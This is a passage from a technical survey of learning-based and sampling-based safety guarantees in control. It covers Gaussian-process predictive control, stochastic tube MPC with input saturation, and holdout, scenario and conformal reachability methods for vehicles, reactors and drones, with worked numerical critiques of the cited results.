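In a simulation, the controller ran on an underwater vehicle while a GP learned the friction. The vehicle's pitch angle was not allowed to fall more than 10° below its target. A predictive controller with only a linear model broke this limit both times the target changed, while the GP-based controller did better.

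Hewing and colleagues report that their controller performed better and more safely on the miniature cars than one that used only the known part of the model. Better mean predictions could explain both improvements, so they do not show that the margins keep the cars within the limits with the stated probability.

### Planning in milliseconds

Calculating a GP's variance takes time proportional to the square of the number of measurements. Hewing and colleagues shortened this calculation by summarising the data with a few points placed along the previous plan. The summary is accurate near that plan, and the new plan usually stays close to it.

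The covariances also add computation. If a car has six state variables, each covariance matrix has 21 different entries, so a planner that optimises means and covariances together handles 27 numbers per step instead of six. A zero-order method avoids this by computing the covariances for the current plan, holding them fixed while it improves the plan, and then computing them again. With Σ fixed, q√(aᵀΣa) is a constant, so the tightened limit is again an ordinary linear limit on the mean. The result can be suboptimal because the planner no longer accounts for how a different route might reduce the uncertainty.

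*L4acados* (Lahr, Näf and colleagues, 2024) combines this method with a fast solver for predictive control. The solver uses sequential quadratic programming, which repeatedly replaces the dynamics with a linear approximation around the current plan and solves the simpler problem. The solver needs only the model's values and slopes at the points of the plan, so any program can supply them. L4acados computes them for all steps of the horizon at once, on a CPU or GPU.

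Lahr and colleagues benchmarked their software on networks with up to 20 layers of 512 neurons, or about five million weights. They set all the weights to zero so that the network's size affected the computing time but not the plan. For horizons of ten or more steps, their software was faster than an earlier tool that builds the network into the solver's equations. They evaluated only the mean prediction and computed no reachable sets, so the benchmark does not show that UPSi could run at this speed.

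The solver can also save time by running one iteration per control step. It computes the slopes before the next measurement arrives, so only the simplified problem is left to solve afterwards. But a plan may still break the real limits after one iteration, as with Prajapat and colleagues' sampling controller.

### Evidence from real vehicles

Lahr and colleagues ran their controller on miniature racing cars and on a full-scale autonomous vehicle performing an ISO lane change, a manoeuvre similar to the one Prajapat and colleagues simulated. The full-scale test shows that GP-based planning is fast enough for a real vehicle. It doesn't check a 99% guarantee, since checking one would take hundreds of runs even if none failed.

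Some newer methods have been tested only in simulation. *Learning-based model predictive control with moving horizon state estimation for autonomous racing* (2025) combines a GP with a method for estimating the car's state. It reports good results on two challenging tracks but leaves experimental validation to future work. Frauenknecht and colleagues also leave hardware tests to future work, once their filter is fast enough. Vignola and colleagues did apply learning on a real small race car, but without the sample bound.

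### Inputs that cannot exceed their limits

A designer can accept a small probability that a car leaves its lane by a few centimetres, but a motor can't exceed its maximum even once. If the noise is bounded, the feedback correction is bounded too, and the planner can reserve part of the motor's range for it. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so however much the planner reserves, a large enough disturbance will make the linear feedback correction exceed it.

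Hewing and colleagues also apply a chance constraint to the inputs. With q = 2 and a plan that uses the whole tightened range, the feedback would push the input past its limit in about one step out of 44, or roughly once a second on their cars. The motor then delivers less than the full correction, so the tube, which was computed for the full correction, is too narrow.

Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini (2026), in *A Stochastic Tube-Based MPC Framework with Hard Input Constraints*, include input clipping in the prediction. Their system is linear, x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, with known matrices A and B, so nothing is learned. The controller applies v + Ke, clipped to the input limits, where v is the planned input and e is the deviation from the plan.

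Suppose the limits are ±1, v = 0.8 and Ke = 0.5. The commanded input is 1.3, but the motor delivers only 1, so the correction is 0.2 instead of 0.5. If v is within the limits, clipping can reduce a correction to zero but never reverse it. The next deviation, before new noise, therefore lies between (A + BK)e with full feedback and Ae with none. With several inputs, the designer has to consider every combination of working and saturated inputs.

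The designer then looks for a matrix P such that eᵀPe shrinks at least by a factor λ < 1 in all these cases. If W is the noise covariance, the average of eᵀPe never exceeds tr(PW)/(1−λ) when the deviation starts at zero. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds r with a probability of at most its average divided by r. At every step, the ellipsoid

eᵀPe ≤ tr(PW)/(ε(1−λ))

therefore contains the deviation with probability at least 1−ε, where ε is now the allowed probability of a violation. This works for any noise with zero mean and known covariance, however large individual disturbances may be.

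The system has to be stable without feedback, because a saturated motor stops responding to changes in the system's state. This excludes the upright pendulum and even the double integrator. The restriction is unavoidable for the pendulum, since unbounded noise will eventually push it too far for a limited motor to bring it back.

Using the factor λ for the saturated case at every step is conservative, because most deviations are too small to saturate the motor. Karam and colleagues therefore derive a smaller factor, and so a faster rate, by weighting the saturated and unsaturated cases by their probabilities. Their proof uses the overall average of eᵀPe in both cases, but deviations that saturate the motor are larger than average, so the bound can be too low.

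For example, let e⁺ = 0.9e + c + w, where c is −0.5e clipped to ±1. Let the disturbance w be ±100 once in 100,000 steps on average and zero otherwise, which gives it a variance of 0.1. After two steps, the mean squared deviation is 0.179, which exceeds the refined bound of 0.118. The slower rate λ = 0.81 gives a bound of 0.181, which holds.

The error hardly matters in the paper's own test, a simulated chemical reactor with small Gaussian noise. The dilution rate may deviate from its normal value by at most 25, and the plan uses up to 24 of this. The feedback correction, calculated from the published matrices, has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The remaining room of 1 is therefore about seven standard deviations, so the input almost never saturates. This makes the test better evidence about the size of the margins than about the effect of clipping.

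Karam and colleagues compared both rates with an existing method that optimises the feedback at every step. Each state limit had to hold with 80% probability at each step. The table shows the average cost over 1,000 runs.

| | Refined rate | Slower rate | Feedback optimised at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit | 77.1 | 79.2 | 67.0 |
| Three limits | 77.1 | 79.2 | 88.8 |
| Five limits | 77.1 | 79.2 | No plan |
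| One tighter limit | 114.0 | No plan | 57.5 |
| Computing time | 1.6 ms | 1.6–1.7 ms | 52–146 ms |

The two ellipsoid methods are at least 30 times faster, and only they run within the stated 2 ms sampling time. Adding limits does not enlarge their margins, since one ellipsoid covers all the limits. The existing method divides the 20% among the limits, so its margins grow with each added limit until it finds no plan.

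The tighter limit requires the second concentration to stay at most 0.15 above its target. With the published matrices, the slower rate needs a margin of 0.18, so even a plan that stays exactly at the target fails the check. This is a false alarm, because under the linear feedback the concentration would have a standard deviation of about 0.005, and for Gaussian noise a margin of 0.0044 would be enough to meet the limit with 80% probability. The refined rate still needs 0.099. Markov's inequality accounts for some of this excess, but the ellipsoid's shape matters more. The ellipsoid is eight times as long in the direction of the second concentration as in that of the first, although both concentrations vary by about the same amount.

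The controller may start its new plan from the state the old plan predicted instead of the measured one, or from a point in between. This guarantees that a plan exists even after a large disturbance, but the real state may already be outside its limits. The 80% applies to each future step as seen from the start of the run, and the controller does not update it after such a disturbance.

A joint guarantee would require much larger margins. For 99% over the 15-step horizon, the union bound allows a violation probability of 0.067% per step. With Markov's inequality, the margins would be 17 times as large as for 80% per step. Margins based on a Gaussian quantile would grow by a factor of only 3.8, but they require Gaussian noise.

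## Reachable sets estimated from recorded or simulated runs

All the methods so far build their sets from a model of the dynamics, and each must assume how wrong that model can be. An engineer can also treat the closed loop as a black box, run it many times on the real machine or in a simulator, and fit a set to the recorded trajectories. The controller can then be a neural network of any size and the noise can be unbounded, because the runs already include their effects.

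A reachable set estimated from recorded or simulated runs covers most future runs but not every possible one. The guarantee holds only if the runs are independent and future runs come from the same distribution, with the same spread of starting states, the same kind of disturbances and the same controller.

### Testing a set on fresh runs

The holdout method takes a set that someone has already built, by any means, and tests it on runs that played no part in building it. The violation rate is the probability that a new run leaves the set. If this rate is above ε, the probability that N independent runs all stay inside is below (1−ε)^N. So if they do all stay inside, the rate is at most ε with confidence 1−β, provided that

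(1−ε)^N ≤ β.

Here β is a probability, not the GP's multiplier. Bounding the violation rate by 1% with 99% confidence takes 459 runs. Bounding it by 0.1% with a one-in-a-million chance of error takes 13,809. N grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with the logarithm of 1/β, and it does not depend on the number of states.

ε bounds the probability that the next run leaves the set, and β bounds the probability that the test runs were too unrepresentative for that bound to hold. If leaving the set at any recorded step counts as a violation, ε covers the whole horizon jointly.

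When the linear limits are known beforehand, the engineer can count the runs that break a limit instead of estimating a set. This avoids false alarms caused by the set's shape, like the one at the corner of the box in the first worked example. Each run that breaks a limit is a real counterexample, at least for the simulator. A set is useful when the limits may change later. If a tube contains 99% of runs and lies within some linear limits, at least 99% of runs respect those limits, even if someone chose them after the test.

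A test that allows no violations can still reject a good system. A system with a true violation rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, would pass the 459-run test only 63% of the time. If k of N runs contain violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is the largest ε for which k or fewer violations still have probability β. A test of 662 runs can therefore allow one violation and still establish the 1% limit with 99% confidence. The same system would pass this test 86% of the time.

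### Certifying a set with the runs that shaped it

Scenario optimisation uses the same runs to fit a set and to bound its violation rate. For example, at most four points determine the smallest box around a cloud of points in the plane, and removing any of the others leaves the box unchanged. More generally, if fitting the smallest set is a convex problem with d free parameters, at most d runs determine the set, and the rest work much like test runs.

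*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) gives a condition for a fit that uses all N runs. The violation rate is at most ε with confidence 1−β if a binomial variable with N trials and success probability ε has probability at most β of being below d.

For one parameter, this is the same as the holdout condition, and bounding the violation probability by 1% with 99% confidence takes 459 runs. A box in the plane has four parameters and takes about 1,000 runs. A tube with a separate box at each of 20 steps has 80 parameters and takes about 10,200. Testing the same tube by holdout would take 459 fresh runs, in addition to those used for fitting.

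### An oscillator and a quadrotor

*Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on simulations of a chaotic two-state Duffing oscillator at time 100 and a six-state quadrotor after five seconds. Starting states were sampled uniformly from a box, and the quadrotor also received random constant inputs.

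Each set contains every state where the sum of a few bell-shaped functions is at least 0.25. Fitting such a set is not a convex problem, so the simple parameter count does not apply. Wait-and-judge, the alternative to holdout, removes each run in turn, refits the set and counts how many removals change it. Each method used 3,000 runs, with β set to 10⁻⁹.

| Runs for fitting | Runs for testing | ε, oscillator | ε, quadrotor |
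|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 0.776 | 0.765 |
| 100 | 2,900 | 0.089 | 0.120 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| 2,990 | 10 | 0.874 | 0.874 |
| 3,000 (wait-and-judge) | none | 0.035 | 0.051 |

Fitting the set to only ten runs makes it too small, and many test runs leave it. When only ten runs are kept for testing, the upper bound on the probability of leaving the set is 87%, even though none of the ten left it. With a more even split, holdout's bound is roughly half that of wait-and-judge for sets of about the same size. Holdout also takes 10–15 seconds instead of 22 minutes for the oscillator, and less than a minute instead of 5.5 hours for the quadrotor.

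Choosing the best of nine splits after seeing the results weakens the guarantee very little, because it raises β only to 9 × 10⁻⁹. Requiring such high confidence does make the bounds much looser. The oscillator's bound of 0.018 corresponds to two violations in 1,500 runs, and the same count would give a bound of 0.006 at 99% confidence.

These sets describe a single instant, so they cannot show that a system stayed within its limits before then. Dietrich and colleagues therefore also fitted a tube over ten seconds for a linear system with two states. Of 1,500 test runs, 138 left the tube at some instant, which gave ε = 0.144. As printed, their fitting condition sums the bell-shaped functions over all time steps, so a run can satisfy it while lying outside the set at most time steps. That may explain the many violations. The holdout bound is still valid because it does not depend on how the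 set was made. For this system, an engineer who knew the matrix could have computed exact zonotopes.

A linear limit is also harder to check on such a set than on a box or an ellipsoid. The set's support function generally has no closed form, so the check needs a numerical search for the largest value of a·x over the set, and it is valid only if the search does not underestimate that value.

Holdout requires splitting the data between fitting and testing. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues avoid this split in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*. Their algorithm fits a set to a few runs, adds the run furthest outside the set to the fitting data, and refits until all the remaining runs are inside. The fewer runs it adds, the lower the bound on the violation rate. They repeated an experiment with the Duffing oscillator 2,000 times, each with 2,000 runs and 99% confidence, and adjusted the other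 methods to give similar or better bounds.

| | Pick-to-Learn | Holdout | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average area of the set | 0.362 | 0.405 | 0.410 |
| Average true violation rate | 0.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Pick-to-Learn's sets were about 11% smaller than those from holdout and missed fewer runs. Its average bound on the miss rate was 3.4%, still almost five times the true rate. All three methods built their sets from monomials in the state variables, of total degree 0 to 10. There are 66 such monomials with two states and 646,646 with twelve.

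### A margin from ranked errors

Conformal prediction, the third method in the table, starts from a predictor and determines how wide a margin to put around its predictions. The engineer records the predictor's error on each of n calibration runs that were not used to fit it. The next run's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n+1 errors. It is therefore at most the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest calibration error with probability at least 1−α, where the brackets mean rounding up.

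Suppose a tube over 20 steps should contain the next run with 95% probability. If each step has its own margin, the union bound allows a failure probability of α = 0.0025 per step, which requires at least 399 calibration runs. Scoring each run by its largest error over the whole horizon reduces this minimum to 19, because a single margin that bounds the score also bounds the error at every step.

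Hashemi, Qin and colleagues split α over all steps and state variables in their 2023 paper *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*. They give the minimum number of runs as (1+δ)/(1−δ), where δ is the required probability for each component. In the example, this is 799 runs, about twice as many as the ranking rule requires.

If each run is scored by its largest error over all steps, the errors need to be scaled first. Without scaling, step 1 gets the same margin as step 20, even if typical errors are 0.01 at step 1 and 0.1 at step 20. If each error is instead divided by the typical error at its step before the largest is taken, a scaled radius of 2 gives margins of 0.02 at step 1 and 0.2 at step 20. The engineer has to choose the scales before looking at the calibration runs.

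The 95% coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as future runs. With 19 calibration runs, the margin is the largest of the 19 errors, and for 13.5% of calibration sets this margin covers less than 90% of future runs. Covering at least 95% of future runs with 99% confidence takes 90 calibration runs, again using the largest error as the margin.

When conformal prediction is given a confidence level, it uses the same binomial formula as holdout and as scenario optimisation with one free parameter. Lin and Bansal (2024), in *Verification of neural reachable tubes via scenario optimization and conformal prediction*, prove that conformal prediction with separate calibration data reduces to a scenario method. The remaining difference is that in holdout the engineer fixes the set in advance and counts the violations, while in conformal prediction the engineer fixes how many calibration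 runs may lie outside the set and then adjusts the set.

Choosing that number after seeing the data requires a correction. In their 2026 comparison, Dietrich and colleagues divide β by the number of possible counts. For 1,500 runs with none outside and β = 1%, this raises the bound from 0.31% to 0.79%. Their separate formula for matching conformal prediction to scenario optimisation can't be right, because for 459 runs and β = 1% it gives ε = 0.02% and a negative number of discarded runs.

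### A tube for 1,200 numbers

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, combine conformal prediction with the verification of neural networks. They build a tube in three steps:

1. They train a network that predicts the whole trajectory from the starting state.
2. A verification tool encloses the network's predictions for all allowed starting states.
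3. Conformal prediction supplies a margin for every state variable at every step, which they add to the enclosure.

The margins form a box, so checking a limit a·x ≤ b means testing whether the largest value of a·x over the enclosure, plus |a₁|r₁ + … + |aₙ|rₙ, is at most b, where r₁, …, rₙ are the margins at that step. A poor network makes the margins wider but does not invalidate the guarantee. Since the largest errors determine the margins, Hashemi and colleagues train the network to reduce a high quantile of the error instead of the mean squared error.

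The paper's main example is a simulated quadcopter with 12 states and a neural-network controller. Each run lasts 100 steps, or five seconds, so the network that predicts the run must output 1,200 numbers. The goal is a tube that contains the whole run with 99.99% probability. Splitting the remaining 0.01% over 1,200 prediction errors would require 12 million calibration runs (the paper gives 24 million, which follows from the doubled formula). Using a single score requires 9,999 runs, and the paper uses 20,000.

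All 10,000 further runs stayed inside the tube. However, the margin is the second-largest error among 20,000 calibration runs. For about 9% of calibration sets, more than 0.02% of future runs, rather than the stated 0.01%, would exceed a margin chosen this way. Training took two hours and computing the tube took less than three minutes, both before operation.

### When future runs differ from the samples

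Hashemi and colleagues measure the gap between a simulator and the real machine by the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between simulated and real runs. If this distance is at most τ, a tube that contains a simulated run with probability p contains a real run with probability at least p − τ.

To guarantee 77% when τ = 22.5%, the tube therefore has to contain 99.5% of simulated runs. With 10,000 calibration runs, the margin is roughly the 9,951st smallest error instead of the 7,701st. If the errors were the magnitudes of a Gaussian variable, the margin would be 2.3 times as wide.

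The correction was tested by increasing the noise after calibration. For an unstable oscillator, the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.1 to 0.138, and for the quadcopter, the noise variance rose by factors of 1.8 and 2.2. The table shows how many of the noisier runs had errors within the margins and how many stayed inside the tube.

| | Quadcopter | Quadcopter | Oscillator |
|---|---|---|---|
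| Assumed bound τ | 15% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Required probability | 80% | 70% | 77% |
| Errors within margin, no correction | 70.9% | 49.6% | 55.7% |
| Errors within margin, corrected | 88.6% | 80.5% | 95.9% |
| Runs inside tube, no correction | 100% | 100% | 56.5% |
| Runs inside tube, corrected | 100% | 100% | 95.9% |

Without the correction, the margins failed in all three cases. The quadcopter's tube still contained every run because enclosing the predictions for all starting states had made it much too large. Such excess size can accidentally protect against a shift, but it can also make a safe system fail a check. The oscillator's tube had no such excess to compensate for the failed margins, because the oscillator started from a tiny region and the tool enclosed the predictions exactly.

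This correction can never guarantee more than 1 − τ. Guaranteeing 99% therefore requires a shift below 1%, however large the tube may be.

The engineer also has to know τ. Hashemi and colleagues confirmed that their shifts stayed within the assumed bounds by comparing the errors in 300,000 runs. Someone with that many real runs could calibrate on them directly and would not need the correction. If the machine has hardly run yet, the engineer has to set τ by judgement.

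Total variation can also exaggerate a harmless change. If every real trajectory of a noise-free system is a millimetre to the left of the simulated one, the total variation distance can be 100%. *When Environments Shift* (2026) also allows distances such as the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far the trajectories have moved.

### Changing the controller

A new controller produces different runs, so a guarantee from the old runs no longer applies. Take the system x⁺ = x + u + w with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, starting at zero. Under u = −0.5x, the state after 20 steps lies outside ±0.4 with probability 0.05%. Reducing the gain to u = −0.1x raises this probability to 7.9%, an increase that no number of runs under the old controller would show.

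A GP's confidence band stays valid when the controller changes because it covers every input in its region, whereas a recorded run contains only the inputs that one controller chose. A stated bound on the distribution shift could in principle cover a small change of controller. But without noise, two controllers can produce different trajectories from almost every start, and the total variation distance between their trajectory distributions is then 100%.

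*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) estimates a model and calibrates its error on recorded trajectories. A new controller or a new distribution of starting states affects the calibration only through the model error. This should help if the error is similar in the states the new controller reaches.

Drawing fresh runs for each new controller restores the guarantee, but testing many controllers requires a correction. Suppose an engineer tests 100 controllers with 459 runs each, and every controller has a true violation rate just over 1%. Each has about a 1% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Dividing β by 100 makes this correction and raises the number of runs per controller only to 917.

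### What a small violation rate can hide

Even if nothing changes, ε is an average over starting states. Suppose a pendulum starts at an angle drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 and falls whenever it starts above 0.99. Its violation rate is 0.5%, which meets a requirement of 1%, but a pendulum that always starts at 1 falls every time. The reachable sets in the earlier sections cover every allowed start, so they would include these falls.

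Such a region can be wide when the system has many state variables. If the starting states are uniformly distributed in a ball, a smaller ball with 1% of the volume has 10% of the radius in two dimensions, 46% in six and 68% in twelve. Dietrich and colleagues (2025) use this to bound how far a system can exceed a limit. If the excess changes by at most L per unit of distance between starting states, and the ball of starting states has radius 1, a violation rate of ε allows an excess of up to L·ε^(1/d) in d dimensions.

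Reducing this excess to 0.1L in six dimensions requires a violation rate of one in a million, which takes 4.6 million runs without a violation to establish with 99% confidence. In twelve dimensions, it takes 4.6 trillion. They conclude that making the guarantee deterministic is rarely worthwhile. An engineer who knows L and can do that many runs could start them from points on a grid and get a deterministic guarantee directly.

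Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, prove that no estimator can avoid this growth. They ask how many random runs it takes to recover the reachable set to within a distance r. In the worst case, with failure probability δ, any method needs at least

(e^(LT)·R/r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2^(n+1)

runs, where n is the number of states, R the size of the starting set, T the duration and L a bound on how fast the dynamics can pull two states apart. For LT = 1, r = R/20 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1,400 runs with two states and 790 million with six. The result concerns the whole set, including any holes. A linear limit depends only on the outermost points, so the bound does not settle how many runs that easier task takes. It also assumes independent samples, whereas some methods choose each new start in the light of earlier runs. In experiments with a robot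 arm, Liu and colleagues found that this improved the results but did not remove the growth with dimension.

A violation rate of 1% per five-second run would mean about seven violations per hour if each run started from a fresh draw. For a 99% chance of an hour without a violation, the rate could be at most about 0.0014% per run, and showing this would take about 330,000 test runs without a violation. Even this calculation is optimistic, because in continuous driving each run starts where the last one ended, and the ends of runs may be distributed quite differently from their starts.

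### Sampled margins in a drone race

*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar et al., 2026) uses samples to check a learned controller during a simulated drone race. One drone has to overtake another and fly through a gate. Four linear limits keep it within a funnel leading to the gate, and a curved limit keeps it out of the other drone's downwash.

One method draws pairs of nearby starting states, applies the same inputs to both, and records the largest distance between paired trajectories at each step. It then simulates the controller from one state and tightens each limit by this distance multiplied by how fast the limit's value can change with the state. For a linear limit, this factor is the length of its coefficient vector a. If the simulated trajectory still reaches its target within the tightened limits, trajectories from nearby starting states should reach it within the original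 limits.

With ε = 10% and β = 0.1%, a common scenario formula, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), gives 158 pairs for one parameter (159 when rounded up). The exact condition would need only 66. But each of about 30 steps has its own distance, and the proof bounds each step separately, then treats the result as a guarantee for all of them. Counting the distances as 30 free parameters raises the bound on the violation rate from 10% to about 30%. Using a single scaled score for each pair, as in the quadcopter study, would lower it to 4.3% with the same samples.

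The method runs a second test on states that fail this check. It places a ball at the edge of the certified region, simulates the controller from 158 random states in the ball, and shrinks the ball if any run fails. A ball with a violation rate above 10% would pass with a probability below 6 × 10⁻⁸, so repeating the test a few times adds little risk of accepting such a ball.

Outside the certified regions, a fallback controller takes over. Across 500 simulated starts, this combination succeeded more often than the alternatives, although its average computing time of 126 ms exceeded the 100 ms between control steps. Smith and colleagues point out that their probabilities apply to the states they sampled, not to those the drone encounters in a race, where the opponent and the switching between controllers influence which states occur.
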